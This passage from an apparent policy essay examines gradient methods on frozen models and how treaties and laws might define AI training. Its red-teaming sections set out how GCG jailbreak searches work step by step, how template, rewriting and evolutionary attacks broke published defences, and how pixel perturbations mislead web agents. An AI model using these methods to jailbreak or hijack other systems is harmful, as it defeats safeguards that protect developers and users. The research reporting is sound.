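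An update test has its own difficulty with this research when researchers check their results. To find out whether a text that TrackStar has picked out influences the model, Chang and colleagues take a single training step on that text and measure how much more likely the model's answer becomes. The attribution changes no weights, but the check briefly changes them in a disposable copy of the model.

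## Searching for inputs by gradient

Attribution uses gradients to explain how a model responded to a given input. Input optimization uses them to find a new input that makes a frozen model respond in a chosen way, as when x moved from 2 to 1.7 in the first section's two-weight example.

Safety researchers use the method mostly for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Interpretability researchers use it too, and some image generators use it to produce what a user asked for. How much the gradients help depends heavily on whether the input is an image or text.

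### Small changes to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. To find one for a photograph, an attacker can change the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label, or in the direction that lowers its loss on a chosen wrong label.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the usual test of a classifier's robustness. The attacker sets a limit, ε, on how far each pixel value may end up from its original value. If a step takes a value past the limit, the software moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection". In the two-weight model with a limit of 0.5 around x = 2, the first step takes x to 1.7. The next would take it to about 1.47, so the software puts it at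 1.5. The loss there is about 0.78, but it could have fallen to zero without the limit. A single search may end at a poor solution, so attackers usually repeat it from several starting points within the limit, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes.

Changes too small to see can have a large effect on a model's score because an image contains so many numbers to change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score is equally sensitive to all of them, though raising some increases it and raising others lowers it. If an attacker randomly raises or lowers each number by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 390 times the effect of changing one number. The gradient shows which way to change each number so that every effect moves the score in the same direction, and the total is 150,528 times the effect of changing one.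 The gradient-based change is therefore about 390 times as strong as the random one, though equally hard to see.

Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, so backward passes make up about half of the computation. Finding the same directions by changing each number separately would take about 150,000 forward passes per step.

The method was so effective that it shaped how researchers tested defences for years. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that simple algorithms of this kind, which need little computation, broke defences for image classifiers far more reliably than any human could. The method still matters because AI agents now read web pages as images. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, reported in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), imperceptible changes to under 5 per cent of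 a page's pixels misled web-browsing agents in 67 per cent of attempts.

Developers also run this search inside training. In adversarial training, the software first searches for a perturbation with the weights held fixed, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. The search is the same calculation that a tester runs on a finished model. An update test would count adversarial training as training because of the second step, but would not count the tester's search.

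### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization uses the same calculation but starts from random noise, with no original image to stay close to. The researcher changes the pixels to raise the activation of one neuron or one channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, did this for every channel of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

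A researcher could also look for the photographs that activate the neuron most, but a photograph shows many things at once, and it may be unclear which of them the neuron responds to. An optimized image contains mainly what raises the activation. One neuron in the article seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images together and optimized them to differ from one another, some of the images had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

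Without further constraints, though, the method mostly produces noise, filling the image with fine patterns that strongly activate the neuron but look like nothing in particular. The objective does not favour natural images, which are far outnumbered by unnatural ones. The network's design also contributes, because some layers shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The article does not fully explain the noise, but describes it as closely related to adversarial perturbations.

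To get recognizable pictures, researchers add regularization, meaning extra terms or restrictions that favour more natural images. The simplest kind penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image after every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another kind shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Searching only among images that a separate generative model can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts reflect the network under study and which come from the generative model.

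Stronger regularization makes the pictures easier to read but weaker evidence about the network. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies the method to vision transformers, including their intermediate layers, and also uses it to produce adversarial examples.

### Why text is harder

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word cannot become slightly different. A backward pass can compute the gradient for a token's embedding. A small step along that gradient, however, leads to a list of numbers that belongs to no token, so nobody could type it. (Someone who can feed numbers directly into the model doesn't need tokens, which is how learned prompts work.)

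Some methods search through embeddings anyway and convert the result to nearby tokens during the search or at the end. The conversion can undo much of the progress. The more successful methods use the gradient only to rank possible replacements for a token:

estimated change in loss = (new embedding − current embedding) × gradient

The attribution patching estimate can be applied to embeddings. One backward pass is then enough to estimate the effect of putting any token in the vocabulary at any position in the prompt.

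As in attribution patching, the estimate can be badly wrong for large changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Suppose the two-weight model accepted only a few values of x, as a language model accepts only certain tokens. At x = 2, with a target of 1, the loss is 2 and the gradient with respect to x is 3.

| New value of x | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
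| 1 | −3 | −1.875 |
| 0 | −6 | −1.5 |
| −4 | −18 | +22.5 |

The estimate ranks −4 as the best replacement, but −4is by far the worst, and the estimate ranks the actual best one last. A search therefore needs to test the promising candidates with forward passes before choosing one.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of search into the best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). GCG looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker adds a short string of tokens, usually 20, to the end of a request. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that starts by agreeing often goes on to comply.

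One step of the search works as follows:

1. The software runs a forward and a backward pass on the current prompt and estimates the effect of every possible single-token replacement in the added string.
2. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 possible replacements.
3. It picks 512 of these at random and runs a forward pass on each.
4. It makes the replacement with the lowest actual loss and starts again.

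An ordinary GCG run takes 500 steps. In one of the original tests, the researchers tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, produce a given text word for word. GCG succeeded in 88 per cent of cases. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, succeeded in only 25 per cent, although the main difference is that it considers just one position per step. Two methods that search through embeddings never succeeded.

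Strings that Zou and colleagues found using open models also worked on some closed ones, in up to 84 per cent of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1 per cent on Anthropic's Claude. An attacker can therefore sometimes run the backward passes on one model and use the resulting strings against another. In a 2026 test on Qwen3-8B, an open model used as a stand-in for a closed one, strings from another model succeeded only 15 per cent of the time.

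The cost is easy to work out with the 2P rule. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens:

- One forward pass takes 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, and a backward pass through frozen weights takes about the same.
- One step takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- A run of 500 steps takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The 500 backward passes account for 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. If the software also computed weight gradients and discarded them, the share would be about 0.4 per cent. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts each backward pass as three forward passes and tests only 128 candidates per step, which raises the share to about 2 per cent of the search.

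This is a small computation by the standards of AI development. Training the same model on a trillion tokens would take more than 100,000 times as much computation. With the toolkit that Ben-Tov and Sharif describe in *TROPT* (2026), a 500-step run on a 12-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on a single workstation GPU.

A gradient-occurrence test with a size threshold is hard to apply when backward passes make up so little of the computation. Counting only the backward passes gives 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP of training in the example, while counting the whole computation in which they occur gives about 500 times as much. For projected gradient descent on an image, counting the whole computation would only double the figure.

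The backward passes are a tiny part of the computation, but they narrow the search considerably. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 600,000 possible replacements at each step. Testing them all once would take 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than twice as much as the whole run. But an attacker without gradients could test a random selection instead, so experiments are needed to show how much the gradient helps.

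### Comparing gradients with random choice

Ben-Tov and Sharif come closest to isolating the gradient's contribution. They compared 14 search methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. They allowed each method 45 attempts per model and up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per attempt, about as much as one GCG run uses. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

Two variants of GCG did best. PAL, which changes how the search picks candidates, had an average rank of about 3, and MAC, which combines gradients from successive steps, averaged about 3.5. GCG itself averaged about 4.5. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5. Differences in average rank of less than 1.48 could be due to chance.

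A search with random candidates thus did not differ significantly from GCG, the method that many red-teaming benchmarks use. The gradient still seems to help, since PAL did clearly better than RAL, but the comparison is imperfect because PAL tested 128 candidates per step and RAL 32. Average ranks also do not show how large the differences in loss were, although methods that reached a lower loss generally produced more successful jailbreaks.

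RAL works without a backward pass, but it needs the model's probabilities for the words of the desired answer. Many commercial services return only text, so an outsider attacking one of them would need a method that uses neither these probabilities nor gradients.

### Gradients against other kinds of attack

Much recent red-teaming uses readable text. An attacker can put the request into a ready-made template, such as a role-playing scene, or have a second language model rewrite it after each refusal. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared both methods with GCG on ten models, using 200 test requests and allowing ten steps per attempt. To succeed half the time against Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, rewriting needed about 3.9 × 10¹³ and templates needed about 2.3 × 10¹³. The table gives success rates after ten steps, in per cent.

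| Model | GCG | Rewriting by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 97 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67 | 75 | 83 |

GCG normally runs for 500 steps, so a limit of ten probably understates what it can do. The last two rows also give a reason to keep it. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training, which made it harder to attack by rewriting and slightly harder with templates, but it was much weaker than the original against GCG. A tester who used only readable attacks would have seen only the improvement.

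The best method also depends on the model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found GCG most effective against Vicuna-7B, while a method that rephrases requests persuasively did better against another open model, Zephyr-7B.

GCG has done less well at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) compared attacks on two models with 4 billion parameters. Simply stating the instruction worked in 11.2 per cent of cases on Qwen3-4B and 6.7 per cent on Gemma3-4B. GCG reached 23.0 and 20.2 per cent, and an attack that made random changes and kept the best result reached 30.0 and 26.3 per cent. Evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revises the most promising attempts, reached 40 and 35 per cent, and the paper's reinforcement learning method reached 42.5 and 35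 per cent.

Chen and colleagues took the GCG figures from an earlier thesis, so the conditions may not match exactly, but their explanation for the gap is convincing. GCG makes the model more likely to start by agreeing, but a successful injection has to make the agent call a particular tool with exactly the right details, such as an email address. Lowering the loss on an agreeable opening does not necessarily make that tool call more likely.

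### Twelve defences and 500 people

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the broadest test of whether defences hold up against determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

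Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one defence, RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt. RPO's designers had also used gradients to find that text. The gradient attack, GCG, succeeded in 96 per cent of cases, and reinforcement learning succeeded in 98 per cent. Against the other defences, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with a language model, or human attackers. They call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

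The study is strong evidence that attackers can break most of these defences without gradients from the target model. It provides much less evidence on how well gradients would have worked, since the only direct comparison was nearly a tie. The reinforcement learning attack also uses backward passes, because the researchers train the attacking language model during the attack.

Nasr and colleagues also tested human attackers, in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and an evolutionary search both attempted 29 combinations of model, defence and task. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of these cases with up to 800 queries each, and at least one participant succeeded in every case. This compares many people with a single run of the search, which might well have done better with several attempts. Of the three participants who tried all 29 cases,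 the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 hacking challenges and found that automated attempts succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. Only 5.2 per cent of attempts were automated, and the people who wrote scripts may already have been more skilled. The study compares automated with manual work and provides little evidence about gradients.

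### How much red-teaming depends on gradients

Most of the text red-teaming in these studies could continue without backward passes through the target model. Human testers, templates, rewriting and evolutionary search don't need them, and these methods broke defences that their designers had thought strong. Anyone testing a closed model from outside already works without them.

Developers and others who have the weights would still lose some ability to find weaknesses. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss unnatural-looking inputs that gradient and other automated attacks find, while automated methods tend not to produce some tactics that people have discovered, such as spreading a request over several messages. The SafeRL result also suggests that the two approaches find partly different weaknesses.

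Gradient attacks on text are still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack methods for models whose weights are available. The best one succeeded in every test against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82 per cent. The task was to make the model output one fixed word, which suits this kind of search much better than a complicated tool call.

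Gradients are harder to replace when the input is an image. A language model can suggest another wording for a request, but it has no similar way to suggest 150,000 tiny changes to pixels. Attackers without access to a model's weights can sometimes craft a perturbation on another model and transfer it, but this still takes backward passes on the other model. A rule restricting backward passes would therefore interfere much more with testing systems that read images than with testing those that read only text.

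### Backward passes while making a picture

Input optimization has uses besides testing. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the GCG procedure to recover a text prompt from a finished picture. An image generator given that prompt would draw something similar. Image generators can also use gradients while making a picture.

Many generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, a second network judges the unfinished picture at every step. The textbook-style *Generative Models* (2026) describes how the classifier's gradient changes the direction of the step:

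guided direction = the model's own direction + λ × ∇ log p(y | unfinished picture)

Here p is the classifier's probability that the picture shows y, for example a dog. The gradient is taken with respect to the picture's pixel values, and λ sets its strength. Each step moves the picture towards something the classifier would recognise as a dog. Guidance improves picture quality but reduces variety. The generator and the classifier both stay frozen. If the generator takes 50 steps and uses guidance at each, it runs 50 backward passes for a single picture.

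The classifier normally needs special training to classify noisy images. *GUIDE* (2024) describes a way to use an ordinary classifier instead. At each step, the software predicts the finished image from the noisy one, runs the classifier on that prediction, and computes the gradient back to the noisy image. The backward pass therefore runs through both the classifier and the diffusion model.

Developers have extended guidance to captions by replacing the classifier with a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the use of this method for video. But generators can often work without gradients. Classifier-free guidance uses only forward passes. The model predicts each step once with the caption and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image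 Generation* (2022) reports that this worked better than guidance by caption gradients. *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024) keeps the classifier but avoids the backward pass, mainly to save computation.

A company whose product used classifier guidance would run backward passes every time a customer asked for a picture. Under a gradient-occurrence test without a size threshold, generating each picture would count as a training run, while a competitor that generated the same picture with classifier-free guidance would not be training.

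## The case for counting every backward pass

In a treaty between rival states, a crude rule that everyone reads the same way may be worth more than a precise one that leads to disputes. This could justify the gradient-occurrence test, even though it looks arbitrary when it treats two makers of the same picture differently.

Nobody appears to have proposed the pure test in the text of a treaty or law. The closest published wording is Article II of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It defines a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by another search or learning method. This is close to an update test, because it would cover training a model without gradients but not searching for an input with the weights frozen.

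### Disputes the test avoids

The same gradient calculation can produce a saliency map, guide a jailbreak search or form part of a training step. An official who had to tell these apart by purpose would need to find out what the researcher wanted, and the researcher's government might have reasons to mislead the official. Automated checks don't solve this. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the intended purpose of a computation can be hard to define in a program. Whether a computation contains a backward pass depends only on its arithmetic.

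An update test doesn't depend on purpose either, but updates are much rarer than backward passes, so an inspector is more likely to miss them. Suppose covert training makes up 1 per cent of the computations in a data centre, and only one in 100 of those includes an update. Cankaya gives the chance of catching at least one violation as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of computations that would show it and n is the number an inspector checks at random. With 300 checks, the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of finding a backward pass but only a 3 per cent chance of finding an update. A 95 per cent chance of finding an update would take about 30,000 checks. The inspector could also follow up a suspicious backward pass by asking for the computations that came after it, but under the gradient-occurrence test the backward pass would be enough to show a violation.

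Officials could also apply the test before a job runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a series of reports on building checks into AI hardware, covers "compute graph declaration", in which an operator declares a job's operations. A reviewer could search the declaration for a backward pass. Searching for an update is less reliable, because one job can save weight gradients for a second job in another building to apply. A search for backward passes can also miss some, because multiplying by Wᵀ is ordinary matrix multiplication and a programmer could write a backward pass without labelling it as one.

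The gradient-occurrence test also makes it unnecessary to decide what counts as a parameter. Take the two-weight model again and add a constant c to its input, so that y = w2 · w1 · (x + c). With c at zero and the other numbers as before, the gradient for c is 3, the same as for x. A developer could tune c on many examples and then add it to every later input. It would affect the model's behaviour as lastingly as a weight does, although w1 and w2 never change. Learned prompts, which are tuned numbers fed to a frozen model in place of words, work in much the same way. *Article II* describes parameters as specifications of how information propagates through a network, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether c is one. The test avoids that argument because tuning c by gradients takes a backward pass whether or not c is a parameter.

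### Accepting false alarms

A state that fears a rival's secret training run may prefer stopping many harmless experiments to missing that run. Cankaya's design is meant for a "covert adversary", a party that would cheat only if it expected to stay hidden. Such a party is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds the expected gain.

This deterrent is weaker if a government can offer a plausible excuse. Under an update test, a government whose data centre is found computing gradients can reply that its researchers were studying a frozen model, and the accuser then has to show otherwise. Under the gradient-occurrence test, the government would be admitting a violation if it gave that reply.

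But false alarms can harm the accuser too. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. A broader definition of training doesn't prevent equipment faults, and it adds many trivial violations that someone has to investigate or ignore. The argument for accepting false alarms is therefore much stronger for a data centre that is supposed to serve only chatbots than for one where researchers also work.

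The gradient-occurrence test would also miss some training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts requires only forward passes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, describes how a developer might make the attempts on the 95 per cent of its computing power under inspection and run the updates on the other 5 per cent, in secret data centres. Inspectors at the declared sites would find no backward passes. The test would classify most of the computation in this run as inference, even though it would classify a saliency map as training.

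### Permitting only declared inference

Some proposals could stop frozen-weight research without mentioning gradients, because they list permitted computations and treat everything else as suspect. One is AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial account, the United States and China would first pause all new training runs, probably through "inference-only verification".

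In the scheme's basic form, a developer declares which model it is running, and devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of the servers. A verifier picks some of the recorded inputs at random and checks that the declared model produces the recorded outputs from them.

Cankaya's version is for two states that do not trust each other's chips:

1. Devices on the network links of a group of servers compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The verifier receives only the hashes.
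2. The operator keeps the data, or a means of reproducing them, and writes a record of what the servers were doing.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre.
4. Separate computers, each trusted by a different party, repeat the declared computation and compare the result with the recorded output. They then check whether it was inference or training and whether the model was on the approved list.
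5. If the computers agree, a minimal verdict leaves the facility.

In principle, all or almost all traffic leaving the servers should be explainable in this way. Random sampling reduces the computing power needed for checks. Cankaya estimates how much a fleet of 200,000 GPUs would need if the sealed facility were replaced by cryptographic proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 100 GPUs could check one request in 1.6 million. A day without a failed check would give 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of inference broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 GPUs.

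*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes a scheme in which the operator has to show that a "policy-compliant computation" on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. If the permitted computation gives a token a probability of p, the token carries −log₂ p bits of information that the computation doesn't explain. That is about 0.014 bits for a probability of 99 per cent, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Better predictions therefore leave less room to smuggle out the results of some other job.

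Suppose a researcher sends a 1,000-token prompt to one of these servers and computes a saliency map instead of a reply. The output is 1,000 numbers, one for each token. The verifier runs the declared chatbot on the same prompt and gets a sentence, so it can't account for the numbers. If the list of permitted computations included the saliency program, the verifier could run that program and reproduce them.

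A backward pass whose results never left the servers would cause no mismatch. To find such jobs, a verifier would need something like the "compute accounting" in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), where the operations in all declared jobs have to add up to the data centre's total capacity. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests accounting for more than 95 per cent of computation, but a few gradient experiments would easily fit into the remainder.

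### Who writes the list

Neither design inherently excludes gradient computation. Cankaya lists distinguishing inference from training as one use of the system, but the sealed facility could also repeat training steps. One of the draft's example rules requires developers to report models during and after training, which assumes that some training takes place. The ICML paper's test depends on the policy the parties have agreed on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes a related system for recording a data centre's traffic, explicitly does not address which workloads a regulator should allow. Frozen-weight research could therefore become unlawful simply because the rules' drafters listed chatbots as an allowed workload and overlooked this research.

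A list of this kind can exclude more than the gradient-occurrence test does. Activation patching uses only forward passes, but swapping an activation changes the output, so it no longer matches the declared model's. The attempts in the reinforcement learning example would also fail to match, because they come from an undeclared model. A list can also allow things the test would exclude, such as an image generator that uses classifier guidance and runs 50 backward passes for every picture.

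Size limits would protect only some researchers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that declared uses comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They consider only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller projects. A student's laptop is well outside that scope. A small experiment inside a leading developer's data centre is harder to leave out, because the verifier wants an account of everything the data centre does. Research on the most capable closed models can't be moved to a laptop.

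Other designs have no list of approved outputs. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief, would limit how much data a rack of servers can exchange with the outside. The suggested limit of 125 megabytes per second is ample for chatbots but would slow the training of a much larger model at least 350-fold, by the company's estimate. It would hardly affect frozen-weight work. At four bytes each, scores for all 2.7 billion components in the Chinchilla example would total about 11 gigabytes and take a minute and a half to send. Another part of the design would obstruct researchers by making each rack a "pure inference appliance" that accepts only approved requests. Lucid Computing acknowledges that this would disrupt fine-tuning, interactive debugging and research code, some of which would have to move elsewhere.

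*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing whether a workload is compartmentalized, a property that inference has and frontier training lacks. Roughly, a compartmentalized workload can be split into pieces that each need only a fixed model, a small input and limited computation. Computing a saliency map would probably qualify, since later computations don't build on its result. If so, this approach would be largely independent of purpose, like the strict test, without treating every gradient as training.

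### Licences and designated facilities

The main objection to the gradient-occurrence test is that it bans measurement along with training. A researcher can take a million gradient readings from a frozen model without making it any more capable. Banning such measurement would be especially awkward under something like Plan A, which is meant to slow the development of more capable AI while research on aligning and controlling it continues.

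Supporters can reply that counting a backward pass as training doesn't have to mean prohibiting it. Article IV of the draft treaty allows some declared training runs under the supervision of an international agency, which may monitor a run, request saved copies of the model and order a pause. Gradient work could be licensed in a similar way, on the simpler condition that the weights have the same hash before and after. Article IV also allows extensions without a fixed limit, although governments may appeal against excessive delays. A wait of months would be a serious problem for a red team that has to test a model before its release.

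Governments could instead confine gradient work to particular buildings. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, discuss a neutral data centre that both sides can verify. *Notes on Software Based Compute Usage Verification* suggests a low-tech version for inference, in which an American and a Chinese technician set up each GPU together in a data centre in Greenland. Governments could use the same arrangement for computing gradients.

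Such a facility might not need to be large. Lucid Computing assumes that a rack of 72 GPUs can sustain about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in low-precision training. At that rate, one rack could do the arithmetic for about 69,000 of the previous section's 500-step GCG runs per day, though small jobs would use the chips less efficiently. But if tracing outputs back to a whole training corpus took as much computation as the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run in the first section, it would occupy the rack for about eight months.

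Access is likely to be a bigger problem than capacity. Developers would have to bring their model weights, which they guard closely, into a building that a rival state helps to run. Harack and colleagues think that, with serious effort, a mutually verified data centre that can compute on confidential data could be possible within a few years. Until then, many developers would probably do without the research.

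Licensing also reintroduces some of the judgement that the strict test was meant to avoid. If officials grant licences by purpose, they have to assess researchers' intentions, although they do so before the work starts and the applicant has to make the case. They could avoid this by approving specific computer programs instead, such as one that computes activation gradients for a named model, leaves its weights unchanged and outputs a limited number of scores. Anyone could then run the program for any reason, and a verifier could check the run by repeating it.

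Cryptographic proofs might eventually do the same without exposing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that already prove whole training steps, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Leaving out the update should not make the proof harder, but proofs take a lot of computation. In one test that Cankaya cites, proving a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model took a GPU more than 13 minutes. Approving programs would suit routine tests better than new research, where the code may change several times a day and each version would need approval.

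## The case for counting only changes to the parameters

Most of those licences would be unnecessary under an update test, because a computation that does not change the parameters would not count as training. Several existing texts use something like this test, but their wording differs, and the answer in hard cases depends on that wording.

### The update test in existing texts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a full draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", the same wording as *Article II* of the web version. Its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches "that update parameters". Comparing hyperparameters (settings that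 developers choose, such as the size of each training step) therefore counts as training if weights change along the way.

The draft also defines "methods used to create frontier models", which include network designs, data curation and training algorithms, but not methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. This definition does not affect how much computation counts as training. It helps set the scope of *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, under which governments would restrict research that improves these methods in ways that make models more capable or AI development more efficient. In their paper, Scher and colleagues word that article differently and refer to methods for training general-purpose systems. A better way to search for jailbreaks on a frozen model would fall outside both versions.

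In the European Union, the definition of training compute affects which companies have legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Paragraph 118 defines training compute in two ways. For most models, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that group, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model, which also includes other compute that adds to the model's capabilities.

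The first definition counts computation only if it leads to a parameter update. It includes the forward and backward passes of a training run but excludes the same passes on a frozen model, which lead to no update. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Three US states count training compute without defining training. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications" that a developer makes to an earlier model. The law defines neither fine-tuning nor material modifications. It defines a model weight as a numerical parameter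 that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine how inputs become outputs, but that definition serves other provisions, such as those on stolen weights. Using it to define training as a change to the weights would be circular, because it already relies on the term "training".

New York and Illinois use nearly the same words as California. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original act applied only to models whose compute had also cost over $100 million, or to models distilled from such a model (trained on its outputs). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops both conditions and repeats California's sentence about which compute to count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also repeats that sentence in the version that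 preceded final passage. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the enacted law in similar terms.

Every activity on the states' list changes a model, so the laws are compatible with an update test, but they don't state one. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

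### Why supporters prefer it

The simplest argument is that an agreement against building more capable models should regulate building models. A training run produces a new model that can be copied, sold or stolen, while computing a saliency map leaves the developer with the same model it had before.

Scher and colleagues add a practical reason for this focus. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. They see no feasible way to stop people from running the many capable models that are already public, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. This argument gets weaker as models improve. They were writing about the models of August 2025, and they accept that AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference too. An update test would still define training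 correctly at that point, but regulating training alone would no longer be enough.

A test that counts only parameter changes also covers training without gradients. In the two-weight model, with weights of 3 and 0.5 and an input of 2, a developer could try lowering the first weight to 2.9. The output falls from 3 to 2.9 and the loss from 2 to about 1.8, so the developer keeps the change and tries another. This takes only forward passes, so the gradient-occurrence test would miss it. The MIRI definition covers it through the words "other search/learning methods".

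A more important example is the attempts a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning, which the gradient-occurrence test also misses. Under the MIRI definition, these attempts are part of the training run, along with the updates they lead to, because the definition covers the whole "computational process". The Commission's wording is less clear. A scored attempt contributes to an update, but a developer could argue that it does not do so "directly".

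For safety researchers, the main attraction is that attribution and adversarial search need no exemption. Researchers don't have to get a new interpretability method listed before using it, and officials don't have to decide whether a jailbreak search is research or preparation for an attack. The test excludes an attacker's search as well as a red team's. That is reasonable for a rule about training, since neither has built a model, but governments would need other laws to deal with the attack.

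Some safety research would still count as training, such as building the imitation tool in *Circuit Tracing* or running the single training step that Chang and colleagues use to check an attribution. Under an agreement with a size threshold, such as the MIRI draft, a single step would fall far below the threshold.

A researcher can change parameters without optimizing them, for example by setting one weight to zero to see what that weight does. A literal update test would cover this experiment, but the MIRI definition probably would not.

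The difference matters more when developers average the weights of two trained models to make a third. For models with 100 billion parameters, this takes one addition and one halving per weight, or about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of a single forward pass on a 1,000-token prompt. It is doubtful whether averaging is a "search/learning method". The Commission avoids the problem by including the compute used to train the original weights in its cumulative measure. A rule based only on whether the weights had changed would cover the new model, but a FLOP count of the change itself would be negligible.

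### Five cases

The two tests classify ordinary training and ordinary inference the same way. They differ on gradient computation that falls between the two, and the update test clearly classifies some of it.

| Computation | What the gradients are used to change | Gradient-occurrence test | Update test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Nothing | Training | Not training |
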